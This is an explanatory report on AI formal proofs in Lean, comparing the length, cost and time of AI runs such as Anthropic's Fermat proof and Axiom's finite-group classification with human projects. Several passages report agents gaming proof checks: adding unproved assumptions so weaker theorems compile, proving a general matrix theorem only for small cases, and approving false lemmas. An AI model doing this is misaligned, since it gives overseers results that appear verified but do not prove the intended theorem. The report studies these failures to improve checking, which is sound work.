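# Judging AI formal proofs by length, cost and time against human formalisation projects

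## What a formal proof is and why its length, cost and speed are compared

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. Formalisation means rewriting the definitions, statements and proofs of a piece of mathematics in such a language. People do this in a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Autoformalisation is formalisation done by an AI system, starting from mathematics that people wrote for other people.

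For decades, formalisation was slow work done by a small number of specialists. In 2026, AI systems took days or weeks to produce formal proofs of very large theorems, including Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups. Comparable human projects had taken years or were planned to take years. The developers of these systems publish figures for length, computation and time, which readers compare with the figures for human projects.

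### What an ordinary proof leaves out

The sum of two even numbers is even, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). Most readers accept that as a proof, although it leaves out where a and b come from and which law of arithmetic justifies the equation. The omissions in research papers are larger. An author may cite a theorem from another paper, leave a calculation to the reader, or rely on a fact that specialists know but nobody has written down.

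This usually works, but sometimes a gap matters. In June 1993, Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles spent a year repairing it, the later part with Richard Taylor. The 1995 version ran to 129 pages, according to *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a post by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models.

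A formal proof must include the steps that a human author would skip. It also cannot rely on a result from a journal article unless somebody has already formalised it, and most of mathematics exists only in prose. Both requirements make formal proofs long.

### A small theorem in Lean

Lean is the proof assistant behind most of the recent AI results. Leonardo de Moura released it in 2013. Here is a complete Lean theorem about even numbers:

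```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The statement runs from `theorem` to `:=`, and everything after that is the proof. The theorem is that if two natural numbers m and n are even (assumptions `hm` and `hn`), then m + n is even. In Lean's library, "m is even" means that m = a + a for some number a. The first two lines of the proof obtain such a number a for m and b for n. The last line gives a + b as the number whose double is m + n, and uses `omega`, an automatic procedure for whole-number arithmetic, to prove the remaining equation. Lean users call such procedures tactics.

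In Lean, a theorem's statement is separate from its proof. A file with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, after `:=` still compiles, with a warning. Without the assumption that n is even, the statement is still well-formed Lean, but it is false (for example, when m = 2 and n = 1), so no complete proof of it will compile.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a less obvious case in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. The Lean line `∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n` looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false even though it compiles. In a large body of code, the line to look for is the headline statement, which is the formal statement of the main theorem the code is meant to prove. Separate tests are needed to check whether it matches the theorem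 people have in mind.

### What the kernel checks

When tactics run, Lean builds each proof as a proof term, an object in a small core language. The statement is the type of that object, roughly as "whole number" is the type of 7. The kernel, the small part of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid, therefore checks a proof by checking that its term has the right type.

According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel only checks proof terms. Tactics only propose terms, so a bug in a tactic such as `omega` could make a good proof fail but could not make the kernel accept a bad one. The same is true when a language model writes the proof. The model may guess wrongly, cite a theorem incorrectly or produce ten thousand clumsy lines, but the kernel will accept only a term that proves the statement. Readers don't need to trust the model, or read all the code it wrote, to believe that the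 statement follows from Lean's axioms.

The kernel is software, and people have found bugs in it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of them in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs. Breitner, who works on Lean, recommends the standard precaution of exporting a proof and running it through several independently written checkers, because they are unlikely to share a bug. He also built a checker that is formally proved correct. He had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. According to the course notes *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, the weaker link is the step from the mathematician's sentence to the Lean statement, which no kernel can check.

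### Mathlib and what a new project gets from it

The first line of the example, `import Mathlib`, loads Lean's community library of mathematics, which defines `Even`. Mathlib dates from 2017, and a human must review every contribution (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025, *Growing Mathlib*). In November 2025 it had 1,927,608 lines, about 65% of them code and the rest comments and blank lines, according to a count in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2025). By July 2026 it had passed two million lines, with 283,067 theorems and 134,678 definitions from 772 contributors (*Lecture 6*). According to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, it covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial portion of graduate mathematics and selected research topics.

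A new project can use anything in the library by name, so it doesn't have to define a group or prove the basic facts of calculus again. Later projects can then use whatever it adds to the library. This reuse makes today's projects, human or AI, cheaper than they would have been ten years ago.

Mathlib helps only with the mathematics it already contains. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, involves 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups, most of which Mathlib still lacks, according to Xena. Anyone formalising the classification has to define the missing groups first, without the human review that Mathlib's own definitions had. The library also keeps changing. Baanen and colleagues warn that code for one version may not compile with a later one, so a finished project either stays with an old version or needs upkeep.

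### Three achievements behind one kind of headline

"AI proves theorem" can describe different events, one of which is the translation of a known proof. In Anthropic's Fermat run, for example, the agents followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles and Taylor's argument. Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalise the same theorem, writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that mathematically the work "tells us essentially nothing", since he was already 99.9% sure that the proof was sound. He thinks the news is how much existing mathematics a machine can now translate.

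An AI system may also prove something new in ordinary prose, with no formal proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models, and more than half came without any Lean code, so people have to check those by hand. OpenAI has since retracted three of them, all without Lean code, over a sign error, which is the kind of mistake a kernel catches.

Some new results also come with a formal proof. In November 2026, an AI-written proof in Lean established the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of the primes. Around 45% of OpenAI's papers also came with Lean code, though Xena counts about 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem, so that theorem still rests on a prose proof.

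Comparing AI with human formalisation projects makes most sense when the task is to translate an informal proof into a formal one, because both the person and the machine start from a proof that mathematicians already accept. When an AI proves a new theorem, the comparable human work is research, which can't be budgeted by the number of pages.

### How an AI run works

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools towards a goal. Suppose the goal is to prove the theorem about even numbers, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The model writes an attempt and sends it to the Lean compiler. If the last line gives `a` instead of `a + b`, the compiler reports that `omega` could not prove the goal. The model uses the error to revise the line and tries again, until Lean accepts the proof or the budget runs out. This works because proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so a wrong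 guess does little harm beyond its cost.

That cost is measured in output tokens, the units of text, often a few characters long, that the model generates and the provider bills for. They include rejected drafts and the model's reasoning between drafts. Anthropic's Fermat run used about six billion output tokens for 13 million lines of Lean, or roughly 460 per line, far more than a typical line contains.

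One agent in one loop cannot manage a theorem that needs thousands of intermediate results. A large run needs a scaffold, the software around the model that divides the work, stores its state and coordinates the agents. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform behind the Fermat run. Letting many agents fill in the `sorry` placeholders in one shared set of files works badly, because each change forces Lean to recompile everything that depends on it and the agents interfere with each other.

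Prove2Me stores every statement separately from its proofs. A proof may import statements that nobody has proved yet, and each of those becomes a task for another agent. The paper's running example is Hao Huang's 2019 theorem about graphs shaped like many-dimensional cubes. One short Lean file derives it from three lemmas about matrices and a small helper result. An agent can work on any of the lemmas without compiling the main theorem, and once all the imported results have proofs, the main theorem is proved too.

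Agents also post false statements. In the same project, one agent built on a lemma that a second agent then disproved. The first agent added the missing boundary condition, and the corrected lemma completed that branch of the proof.

Human projects often use a blueprint, a readable plan that breaks a proof into small statements and shows how they depend on each other. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes one such blueprint, for the prime number theorem. Volunteers had been working through it slowly in a few spare hours at weekends, and participants in a 2025 workshop finished it in five eight-hour days.

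AI runs differ in how much of their plan comes from people. When the AI agent Gauss worked on the prime number theorem in 2025, people wrote the blueprint, though a language model supplied some of the informal proofs. In the Fermat run, humans wrote no Lean beyond the one-line goal, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. But the opening of that proof follows the blueprint of Buzzard's project, and the agents adapted 106 files from his project and one other. Counting a run's tokens or days leaves out this earlier human work.

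### Why the figures are hard to compare

People report AI runs in lines, tokens and days, but human projects in years and grants. Converting between these figures requires assumptions that headlines rarely include. People still use the figures to conclude that the AI was cheaper, that it was faster, and that AI has become more capable in general. Each conclusion could be true without the others, so each needs to be checked separately.

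Of the three measures, cost has the least public evidence. Buzzard had £1 million for five years, and he wonders in his post whether Anthropic spent more than that in 11 days. Even two AI runs can be hard to compare. Chen and colleagues list formalisations of a combinatorics textbook, which took 130,000 lines and about $100,000, and of a textbook on bandit algorithms, which took 151,000 lines and about $400. The first cost is estimated from per-token charges, while the second is the price of two monthly subscriptions. Chen and colleagues warn that the two are not comparable, so the 250-fold gap does not measure progress.

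The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* compares Claude's 11 days with a five-year grant. Dozens of agents worked in parallel during those 11 days, and the five years are a funding period, which may differ from the time the proof alone would take. Buzzard's grant also covers additions to Mathlib and a document through which people can explore the modern proof. The comparison also depends heavily on which human project is chosen. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, a formalisation of work by Peter Scholze, took about eighteen months. In 2023, Terence Tao and his collaborators formalised a new result in combinatorics, the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem, in about three weeks.

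The conclusion about capability has the widest implications. Buzzard expects that current research will soon be formalised as it is done. Some enthusiasts want to formalise all of mathematics now. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports this in principle but warns that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage. A single success is weak evidence for such large forecasts, because it doesn't show how often similar attempts fail or why this one worked. Chen and colleagues concede that the data from their own projects cannot separate the effect of newer models from that of a better scaffold, because the two arrived together.

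## Recording the claim: what AI formalisation runs have reported

Announcements of AI formalisation runs usually lead with lines of code and days. It helps to fill in the same, fuller record for every run before drawing conclusions from it:

- Theorem: what the developers say the system proved, in ordinary words.
- Source text: the book or papers that the system translated, and their length.
- Model: the language model, and whether people outside the company can use it.
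- Scaffold: the software that divided the work and kept track of it.
- Agents: how many, and whether that means agents working at once or every agent launched during the run.
- Lines: the total, and how much of it a program generated or came from other projects.
- Declarations: the total, and which kinds of item it includes.
- Tokens: output tokens, and input tokens if the developers give them.
- Elapsed time: the start, the end, and the event that counts as the end.
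- Human input: who chose the route through the proof, set priorities, wrote statements or repaired the mathematics.
- Failed attempts: earlier runs that did not finish, and code that the developers threw away.
- Undisclosed: any item above for which no figure is public.

Anthropic has published more detail about its Fermat run than most developers have about theirs, so it makes a good worked example.

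### Anthropic's Fermat run

On 4 September 2026 Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its Claude agents had written in August. The theorem in the code is the elementary statement about whole numbers. The source text is a 154-page exposition from 1995 by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor.

The argument is by contradiction. Every whole number above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, so the proof only has to rule out exponent 4 and exponents that are odd primes. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some large prime p. The numbers a, b and c define the Frey curve, an elliptic curve (a curve with a certain kind of cubic equation). A theorem of Barry Mazur implies that the curve's "mod p representation", which records how certain symmetries act on some of its points, does not break into simpler pieces.

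Wiles's argument then shows that the curve is modular, meaning it comes from a modular form, a highly symmetric function. The proof of modularity starts from the Langlands–Tunnell theorem at the prime 3 and switches to the prime 5 when 3 does not work. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet shows that the representation must also come from a modular form of weight 2 and level 2. No such form exists, so a, b and c cannot exist.

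The agents proved these deep theorems only in the cases that the argument needs. According to Xena, the agents' version of Mazur's work handles only p ≥ 17. An older human formalisation covers the smaller primes, since it proves Fermat's Last Theorem for "regular" primes, which include every odd prime below 37.

The run used a general-purpose internal research model that Anthropic calls roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, so outsiders cannot repeat it with the same model. The scaffold combined Prove2Me with software based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. "Dozens" of agents worked together and produced about six billion output tokens. Anthropic gives neither the exact number of agents nor a cost, so the $300,000 that The Next Web calculates from public prices is an illustration.

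Sources differ even on the number of lines. Anthropic reports about 13 million, or about 10.5 million without generated boilerplate, the standard passages that a program adds to many files. Xena counts over 13.4 million for the whole code base. These totals exclude Mathlib, which the proof also depends on.

The agents proved about 30,300 theorems on the platform, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them. The other 800 or so are correct but unnecessary. The 29,511 include only the statements that the agents posted on the platform for one another. The files that prove them contain about 533,000 further lemmas, according to Anthropic, which brings the total to about 562,500 theorems and lemmas, excluding definitions. The 29,511 figure is therefore not comparable with another project's total of declarations.

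The 11 days run from the early hours of 7 August to about 10 pm on 17 August, US Eastern time, when the last statement was proved. At that point Lean had checked each proof separately, assuming the statements that proof relied on were true. The team recompiled all the proofs the next morning and built them as a single Lean project the day after. Publication came 28 days after the start. Eleven days is a fair figure for writing the proof, but it leaves out the later checking.

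The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems on day 2 and more than 10,000 by day 6, so most of the 30,300 came in the second half of the run. They often greatly overestimated how long the work would take. On the morning of day 5, their shared plan still allotted one to three weeks to the rest of Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening. Later they estimated that another step would take weeks, but it took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part in a different form.

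### How the first attempts failed and what Prove2Me changed

Several attempts before this run had failed. According to Anthropic, the agents had some early success but quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. Chen and colleagues add that the agents lost track of dependencies and duplicated work.

Suppose an agent needs a lemma about modular curves. Another agent may have already proved it, be halfway through proving it, or have found that it is false. Without a reliable shared list, the first agent has to search through a huge and changing body of code or prove the lemma again. A language model can also lose details over a long task, including what it was doing and why.

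Prove2Me kept the plan outside the agents' memory. It recorded which statements each proof depended on in a graph, which the agents used to decide what to prove next. Each theorem also had a description in ordinary language that the agents could search to find results to reuse, which Anthropic says led to a simpler proof.

Chen and colleagues explain that an agent that suspects a statement is false can submit a formal proof of its negation, so that other agents don't use tokens trying to prove the original. A proof must also come with an explanation in ordinary language, so that other agents can follow the idea without reading the code.

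In the Fermat run, before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true. These reviewers caught several mistakes but also made some. On the last morning, one approved a false lemma, and a second agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about. That evening, about an hour and a half before the end, another approved lemma was found to be false. It relied on two maps being equal whenever they agree after multiplication by a number r, but such maps can differ by a point that multiplication by r sends to zero. The reviewer missed this until another agent objected.

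Code from the failed attempts makes up about 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the final proof, or about 735,000 lines if the total is 10.5 million. The 7% includes only code that survived, and an attempt can use many tokens without adding any code to the final proof. Anthropic does not report how long the failed attempts took or how many tokens they used. Its figures of 11 days and six billion tokens appear to cover only the successful run, so the whole effort was larger.

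### What people contributed to the Fermat run

Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher whose Columbia group developed Prove2Me, gave the agents occasional instructions. Anthropic quotes two of them: "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon." A Jacobian is a geometric object built from a curve, and Mazur's argument uses the Jacobians of modular curves. Both instructions concern what to work on next, not how to prove it.

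Instructions like these could still save a lot of time, because a person who knows the proof can see which missing piece is delaying the rest. Anthropic does not say how many Peng gave. A human reviewer also commented on the mathematics during the run. The one comment in Anthropic's timeline was about which of Mazur's arguments the agents had used, and it came about five hours after they had finished that part, too late to help with it.

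The agents adapted 106 of the proof's 60,474 files from human projects. That is less than 0.2%, but the share of files is a poor measure of how much the human code helped, because some of it went into the machinery of Wiles's argument, one of the hardest parts of the proof.

Anthropic's post and timeline leave several entries in the record empty. They omit the number of input tokens, the staff hours, and the time people spent building the scaffold. They also do not specify whether a person or the agents chose the 1995 route. That choice matters for a claim of autonomy because picking a workable proof is part of planning a formalisation.

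### Axiom's classification of finite simple groups

The longest formal proof so far comes from Axiom Math, a company that builds AI systems for mathematics. It concerns the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification lists all the finite simple groups: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, sixteen infinite families of Lie type, and the 26 sporadic groups.

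The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports 2.05 million declarations and 715 papers and books.

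The most detailed account of the run is a Chinese-language article, 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026). It describes a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, which agents began to claim on 2 October. Some agents broke theorems into parts, some searched for existing results, some wrote proofs, and others reviewed statements or merged code. Axiom's system, AxiomProver, coordinated them and used a changing mixture of models, which the company has not named.

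Early in this run, agents repeatedly proved weaker theorems than the project needed by adding an assumption to a statement and then proving the statement from it. Lean accepts such a proof because the conclusion follows from the assumption, but the assumption remains unproved. 机器之心 reports that Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that rested on such assumptions.

By 10 October the agents had proved that the Monster, the largest sporadic group, is simple. Three days later the project nearly stalled. Dozens of agents wrote code all day but completed only one milestone task, because the remaining tasks were too large and contained many hidden, unsolved subtasks. Axiom split up the tasks and required agents to explain how the small proofs would combine into the result the project needed. In both this run and Anthropic's, people had to reorganise the work before the agents could finish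 it.

#### Errors in the published proof

Axiom counts 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the published literature, besides many minor errors such as misprints and missing assumptions. One of the 34 was in Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith's work on "quasithin" groups, which had filled a famous gap in the classification in 2004. A lemma there stated that two quantities were equal, but an agent found a group, SL₂(5), for which one of them is 1 where the equation requires 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality made the lemma true, but the team then had to rework later steps that had used the equation.

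The largest problem was in a 1986 argument by John Walter for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main tools of the classification. Walter assumed that a certain operation on a group in one family always produces a group in the same family. The agents found a counterexample in PSL₂(49), from which the operation can produce PSL₂(7), a group outside the family. This invalidates Walter's proof, although the theorem is still true.

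Axiom consulted two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and a theory Solomon published in 1976 suggested another route. The agents then stated and proved a new result in group theory to complete that route. According to 机器之心, Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter route that did not need the new result.

Part of the source was wrong, and repairing it took some original mathematics, so the run was more than a translation, and "AI agents did it in 24 days" leaves out some of the people involved. Cureton and colleagues list 31 contributors: a principal investigator, eight people for mathematics and 26 for engineering, with four in both groups. They do not say how much time each person spent. Searches turned up no figure for the run's tokens or cost.

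#### The code that Axiom started from

Axiom's agents also started from other people's formal proofs. Besides Mathlib, they used about 1.2 million lines from a project called Qiuzhen-CFSG, according to 机器之心. That is just under 3% of the final 43.1 million lines.

Those lines probably come from a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing, including several members of its Qiuzhen College. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes the team's AI system, FormaTheoria. Between 22 January and 2 August 2026, the system formalised four theorems that are steps towards the classification. One was the Feit–Thompson theorem, that every finite group of odd order is solvable, meaning that it breaks down into cyclic groups of prime order.

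FormaTheoria worked from 15 books and papers totalling 1,037 pages and produced more than 994,000 lines. The result contains 30,298 mathematical statements with 186,187 dependencies, and the longest chain of dependencies is 458 steps. The system finds the literature it needs, translates it and writes the proofs, but it stops and asks a person when something is in doubt. Its longest single run lasted 9.17 days.

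If this is the code Axiom used, the 24 days came after about seven months of work by another AI-assisted project, and the headline figure would leave out much of the time spent on the early part of the classification. Still, most of the proof was left to do. In early September, Zhou Yuan of the Tsinghua team said a complete formalisation was still a very long way off, and Axiom announced one less than two months later.

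### Axiom's Stacks Project

On 4 November 2026, Axiom released a formalisation of the Stacks Project, an open-source reference work on algebraic geometry that Johan de Jong of Columbia University started in 2005. The original has about 7,500 pages, and hundreds of mathematicians have contributed to it. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* gives the Lean version's length as about 16 million lines.

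The first item in the record is harder to fill in here because the Stacks Project has no main theorem. It is a library of thousands of definitions and results, each of which could be wrong in its own way. But the source text is unusually well suited to formalisation. Its editors require a proof for every theorem, explicit assumptions, and references to the exact earlier results that each step uses, so the text already contained much of the planning that other projects have to do.

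Axiom describes "coordinated swarms" of agents, but no figures were found for the number of agents, the tokens they used or the time they took. The release came about a week after the classification, but the two projects may have overlapped, so that gap is not a measure of how long the work took.

### Smaller runs

The same record is useful for smaller projects, which often used much less computation. In early 2026, Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues reported that 30,000 AI agents had formalised a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics in about a week. The book has about 500 pages, and the Lean version has 130,000 lines and 5,900 declarations.

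That is far more agents than the dozens in the Fermat run, which produced about 100 times as many lines. The two figures probably count different things, since a system can start a new agent for every small task or keep a few agents working for days. Token counts would be a better measure of the computation each run used.

The textbook agents shared one codebase, and every change had to go through a queue before it was merged. Chen and colleagues report that this queue was the main bottleneck in large runs of this kind. Adding agents doesn't help much if their finished work has to wait to be merged.

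Josef Urban, a researcher in automated reasoning, used a much simpler set-up to formalise a topology textbook, running a single coding agent in a loop with a proof checker. The agent wrote about 130,000 lines in two weeks. Urban used Megalodon, a proof assistant with a much smaller library than Lean's, although Chen and colleagues describe the result as Lean code. The line count matches that of the combinatorics textbook, but a line of Megalodon and a line of Lean may cover different amounts of mathematics.

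Math Inc.'s Gauss agent formalised the strong prime number theorem in 2025. This version of the prime number theorem also bounds the error in the estimate of the number of primes up to x. The code has about 25,000 lines. Gauss had a human-written blueprint, so this was a different kind of task from the Fermat run.

OpenAI has formalised a result on the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. The formalisation reportedly has 1.2 million lines and took three weeks. Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much background mathematics the system had to formalise first, since that can easily take more lines than the result itself.

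After the Fermat run, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents worked together through Prove2Me, and Anthropic reports that this took three days. The company concludes that people with ordinary subscriptions could formalise major results with the right scaffold. This one success is encouraging, but the researchers used a platform that a colleague had designed, and outsiders may find it harder.

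### The runs side by side

In the table below, "not found" means no figure turned up, although the developers may have published one. The declaration counts do not all include the same kinds of item, and the agent counts may not either.

| Run | Lines | Declarations | Elapsed time | Agents | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13.4 million | 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 lemmas; definitions not found | 11 days, without failed attempts | dozens | about 6 billion, apparently without failed attempts |
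| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | 2.05 million | 24 days, without work on reused code | dozens | not found |
| Four theorems towards the classification (Tsinghua) | over 994,000 | 30,298 statements | about 6 months between first code and last theorem; reported as 7 | not found | not found |
| Stacks Project | about 16 million | not found | not found | "swarms"; number not found | not found |
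| Unit distance problem | 1.2 million (reported) | not found | 3 weeks (reported) | not found | not found |
| Algebraic combinatorics textbook | 130,000 | 5,900 | about 1 week | 30,000 | not found |
| Topology textbook (Megalodon) | about 130,000 | not found | 2 weeks | 1 | not found |
| Strong prime number theorem | about 25,000 | not found | not found | not found | not found |
| Vinogradov's three primes theorem | not found | not found | 3 days | number not found; 3 subscriptions | not found |

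## Checking what was actually proved

The length and cost of a proof matter only if the code proves the theorem in the headline. In a post on Xena of 12 November 2026, Kevin Buzzard sets out four questions to ask about any body of Lean code, particularly if an AI wrote it. Paraphrased, they are:

1. Is the formal statement the same theorem as the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that exact statement?
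4. Does the proof depend on a bug in Lean's kernel?

Software can do most of the checking that a proof compiles, uses only accepted axioms and doesn't rely on a kernel bug, but someone who understands the mathematics and can read Lean has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem.

### Does the Lean statement match the theorem?

Buzzard's example is a misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows a, b and c to be 0. The code below first proves that this version is false. It then gives a second misstatement, invented for this report, in which the inequality meant to exclude 0 is the wrong way round.

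```lean
import Mathlib

-- False: take a = b = c = 0 and n = 3.
example : ¬ ∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n :=
  fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)

-- True, but only because no natural number is below 0.
theorem not_fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : a < 0) (hn : n ≥ 3) :
    a^n + b^n ≠ c^n :=
  absurd ha (Nat.not_lt_zero a)
```

The correct statement assumes 0 < a and 0 < b. Leaving out those assumptions is fairly harmless, because no proof of the false statement will ever compile and somebody will eventually ask why. Reversing the inequality is worse, because `not_fermat` has a complete one-line proof but proves nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem. The errors to worry about are those that make a theorem easier to prove, such as an assumption that can never hold, a missing case or a definition that is too loose.

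Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line using only whole-number arithmetic. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to read. According to Xena, the file with Axiom's statement imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 files of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library. About 5,600 of those lines (roughly 2%) contain the definitions that the statement depends on, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully.

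He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If a slip in the definition of the Monster made it describe some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list of finite simple groups, the theorem would be false, and no proof would compile. The argument is weaker when a definition is so loose that it lets extra groups onto the list, because the theorem would still be true and might be easier to prove.

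An open problem has no proof to help test whether its formal statement is correct. For example, a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, proposed for Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

Hard theorems can have short statements. In October 2026 OpenAI's model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for rigging. How much a reader has to check depends mostly on whether Mathlib already has the definitions.

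People can also decide on the exact statement to be proved before the AI starts. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) describes a benchmark of 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources. Mathematicians with Lean experience wrote and audited each target statement, and the agents had to supply the proof and any missing definitions and lemmas.

### Lean code that proves a different theorem

Sometimes the Lean code is correct but its headline statement isn't the accompanying paper's main theorem. Buzzard counts about 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October 2026 release. In around 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the formalisations were incomplete.

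His example is a paper on Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960. The conjecture is about local rings, algebraic objects that describe a shape near a single point. The multiplicity of a local ring is a whole number that measures how irregular the shape is at that point. It is 1 at a smooth point of a curve and 2 where two smooth branches cross. Lech conjectured that multiplicity cannot go down along a flat map from one local ring to another. Flatness is a condition that makes the second ring vary evenly over the first.

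The paper claims to prove the conjecture with no restriction on dimension, residue field or characteristic, but the main statement in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls this "already an impressive achievement", though the full conjecture still depends on the prose proof. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, believes the code for the release's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap.

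Buzzard's figure of 290 does not match his statement that around 45% of the 722 papers, or about 325, came with Lean code. He may be counting papers in one case and theorems in the other, since the 722 papers cover only 372 problems.

Counts from early October are lower. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported on 8 October that 162 of the manuscripts had their main result checked in Lean. Two days later, Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the problems, or about 156 of 372, had a complete Lean certificate. Buzzard's total also includes 38 partial formalisations, and without them it falls to about 252. New code may explain some of the remaining difference, because OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to provide more formalisations as it obtained them.

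A "Lean" label on a paper can therefore mean several things. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) puts a Lean badge on each family of papers that has a formalisation in OpenAI's repository, but the badge doesn't show which theorem the code proves. In mid-November, Buzzard wrote that for many of the papers nobody had yet run all the tests, though he had no reason to expect any to fail.

Even when the statements match, the Lean proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened when OpenAI's model proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up". An agent that finds a gap in a written argument can repair it or prove the theorem another way, and Lean will accept the result either way. The formal proof then shows that the theorem is true, but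 not that the written proof is correct.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. This is a worst-case result, so people and machines can still translate particular papers well, but no program can guarantee a good translation of every text.

### An audit of formalised textbooks

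A formalised textbook has hundreds or thousands of statements, and each can be wrong separately. In June, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) audited three AI formalisations in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*. One was their own, OpenMath, which covers a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations. The other two were the output of RepoProver, the system behind the algebraic combinatorics formalisation, and of M2F, which had formalised hundreds of pages of analysis.

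They gave a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each informal statement and its Lean version, without the proof. The model had to decide whether each statement implies the other. If both implications hold, the Lean statement is faithful. If the Lean statement implies the informal one but not vice versa, it is stronger, which is acceptable. If the Lean statement doesn't imply the informal one, it is divergent.

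As a cross-check, a model translated each Lean statement back into ordinary language without access to the original informal statement. A model from a different family, gpt-oss-120b, then compared the translation with the original.

| Formalisation | Statements in the direct comparison | Divergent, direct comparison | Divergent, back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath | 95 | 42% | 40% |
| M2F | 1,864 | 25% | 26% |
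| RepoProver | 1,438 | 18% | 19% |

Nearly a fifth of the statements in RepoProver's code diverged, even though the code is almost perfect by the usual measures. It has no added axioms, and its only `sorry` placeholders are five intentional ones for exercises. Meek and colleagues conclude that measures based on compilation substantially overstate quality.

The most common fault in the inspected OpenMath statements was incompleteness. One textbook definition introduces three quantities, but the Lean version defines only one. In other cases, the agent added an assumption that the textbook theorem doesn't need, such as a bound on the size of a matrix. The worst case was a theorem about n × n matrices for every n, which the agent proved only for n = 1 to 7, with a separate proof for each. All seven proofs compile, but they don't establish the theorem for larger n.

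Two of the researchers also graded 20 OpenMath statements. They agreed with all 10 of the model's favourable verdicts and with 8 of its 10 divergent ones. The other two verdicts relied on a misreading of a standard Mathlib convention. If that pattern held for all 95 statements, OpenMath's true divergence rate would be about 34% instead of 42%, but 20 statements are too few to be sure.

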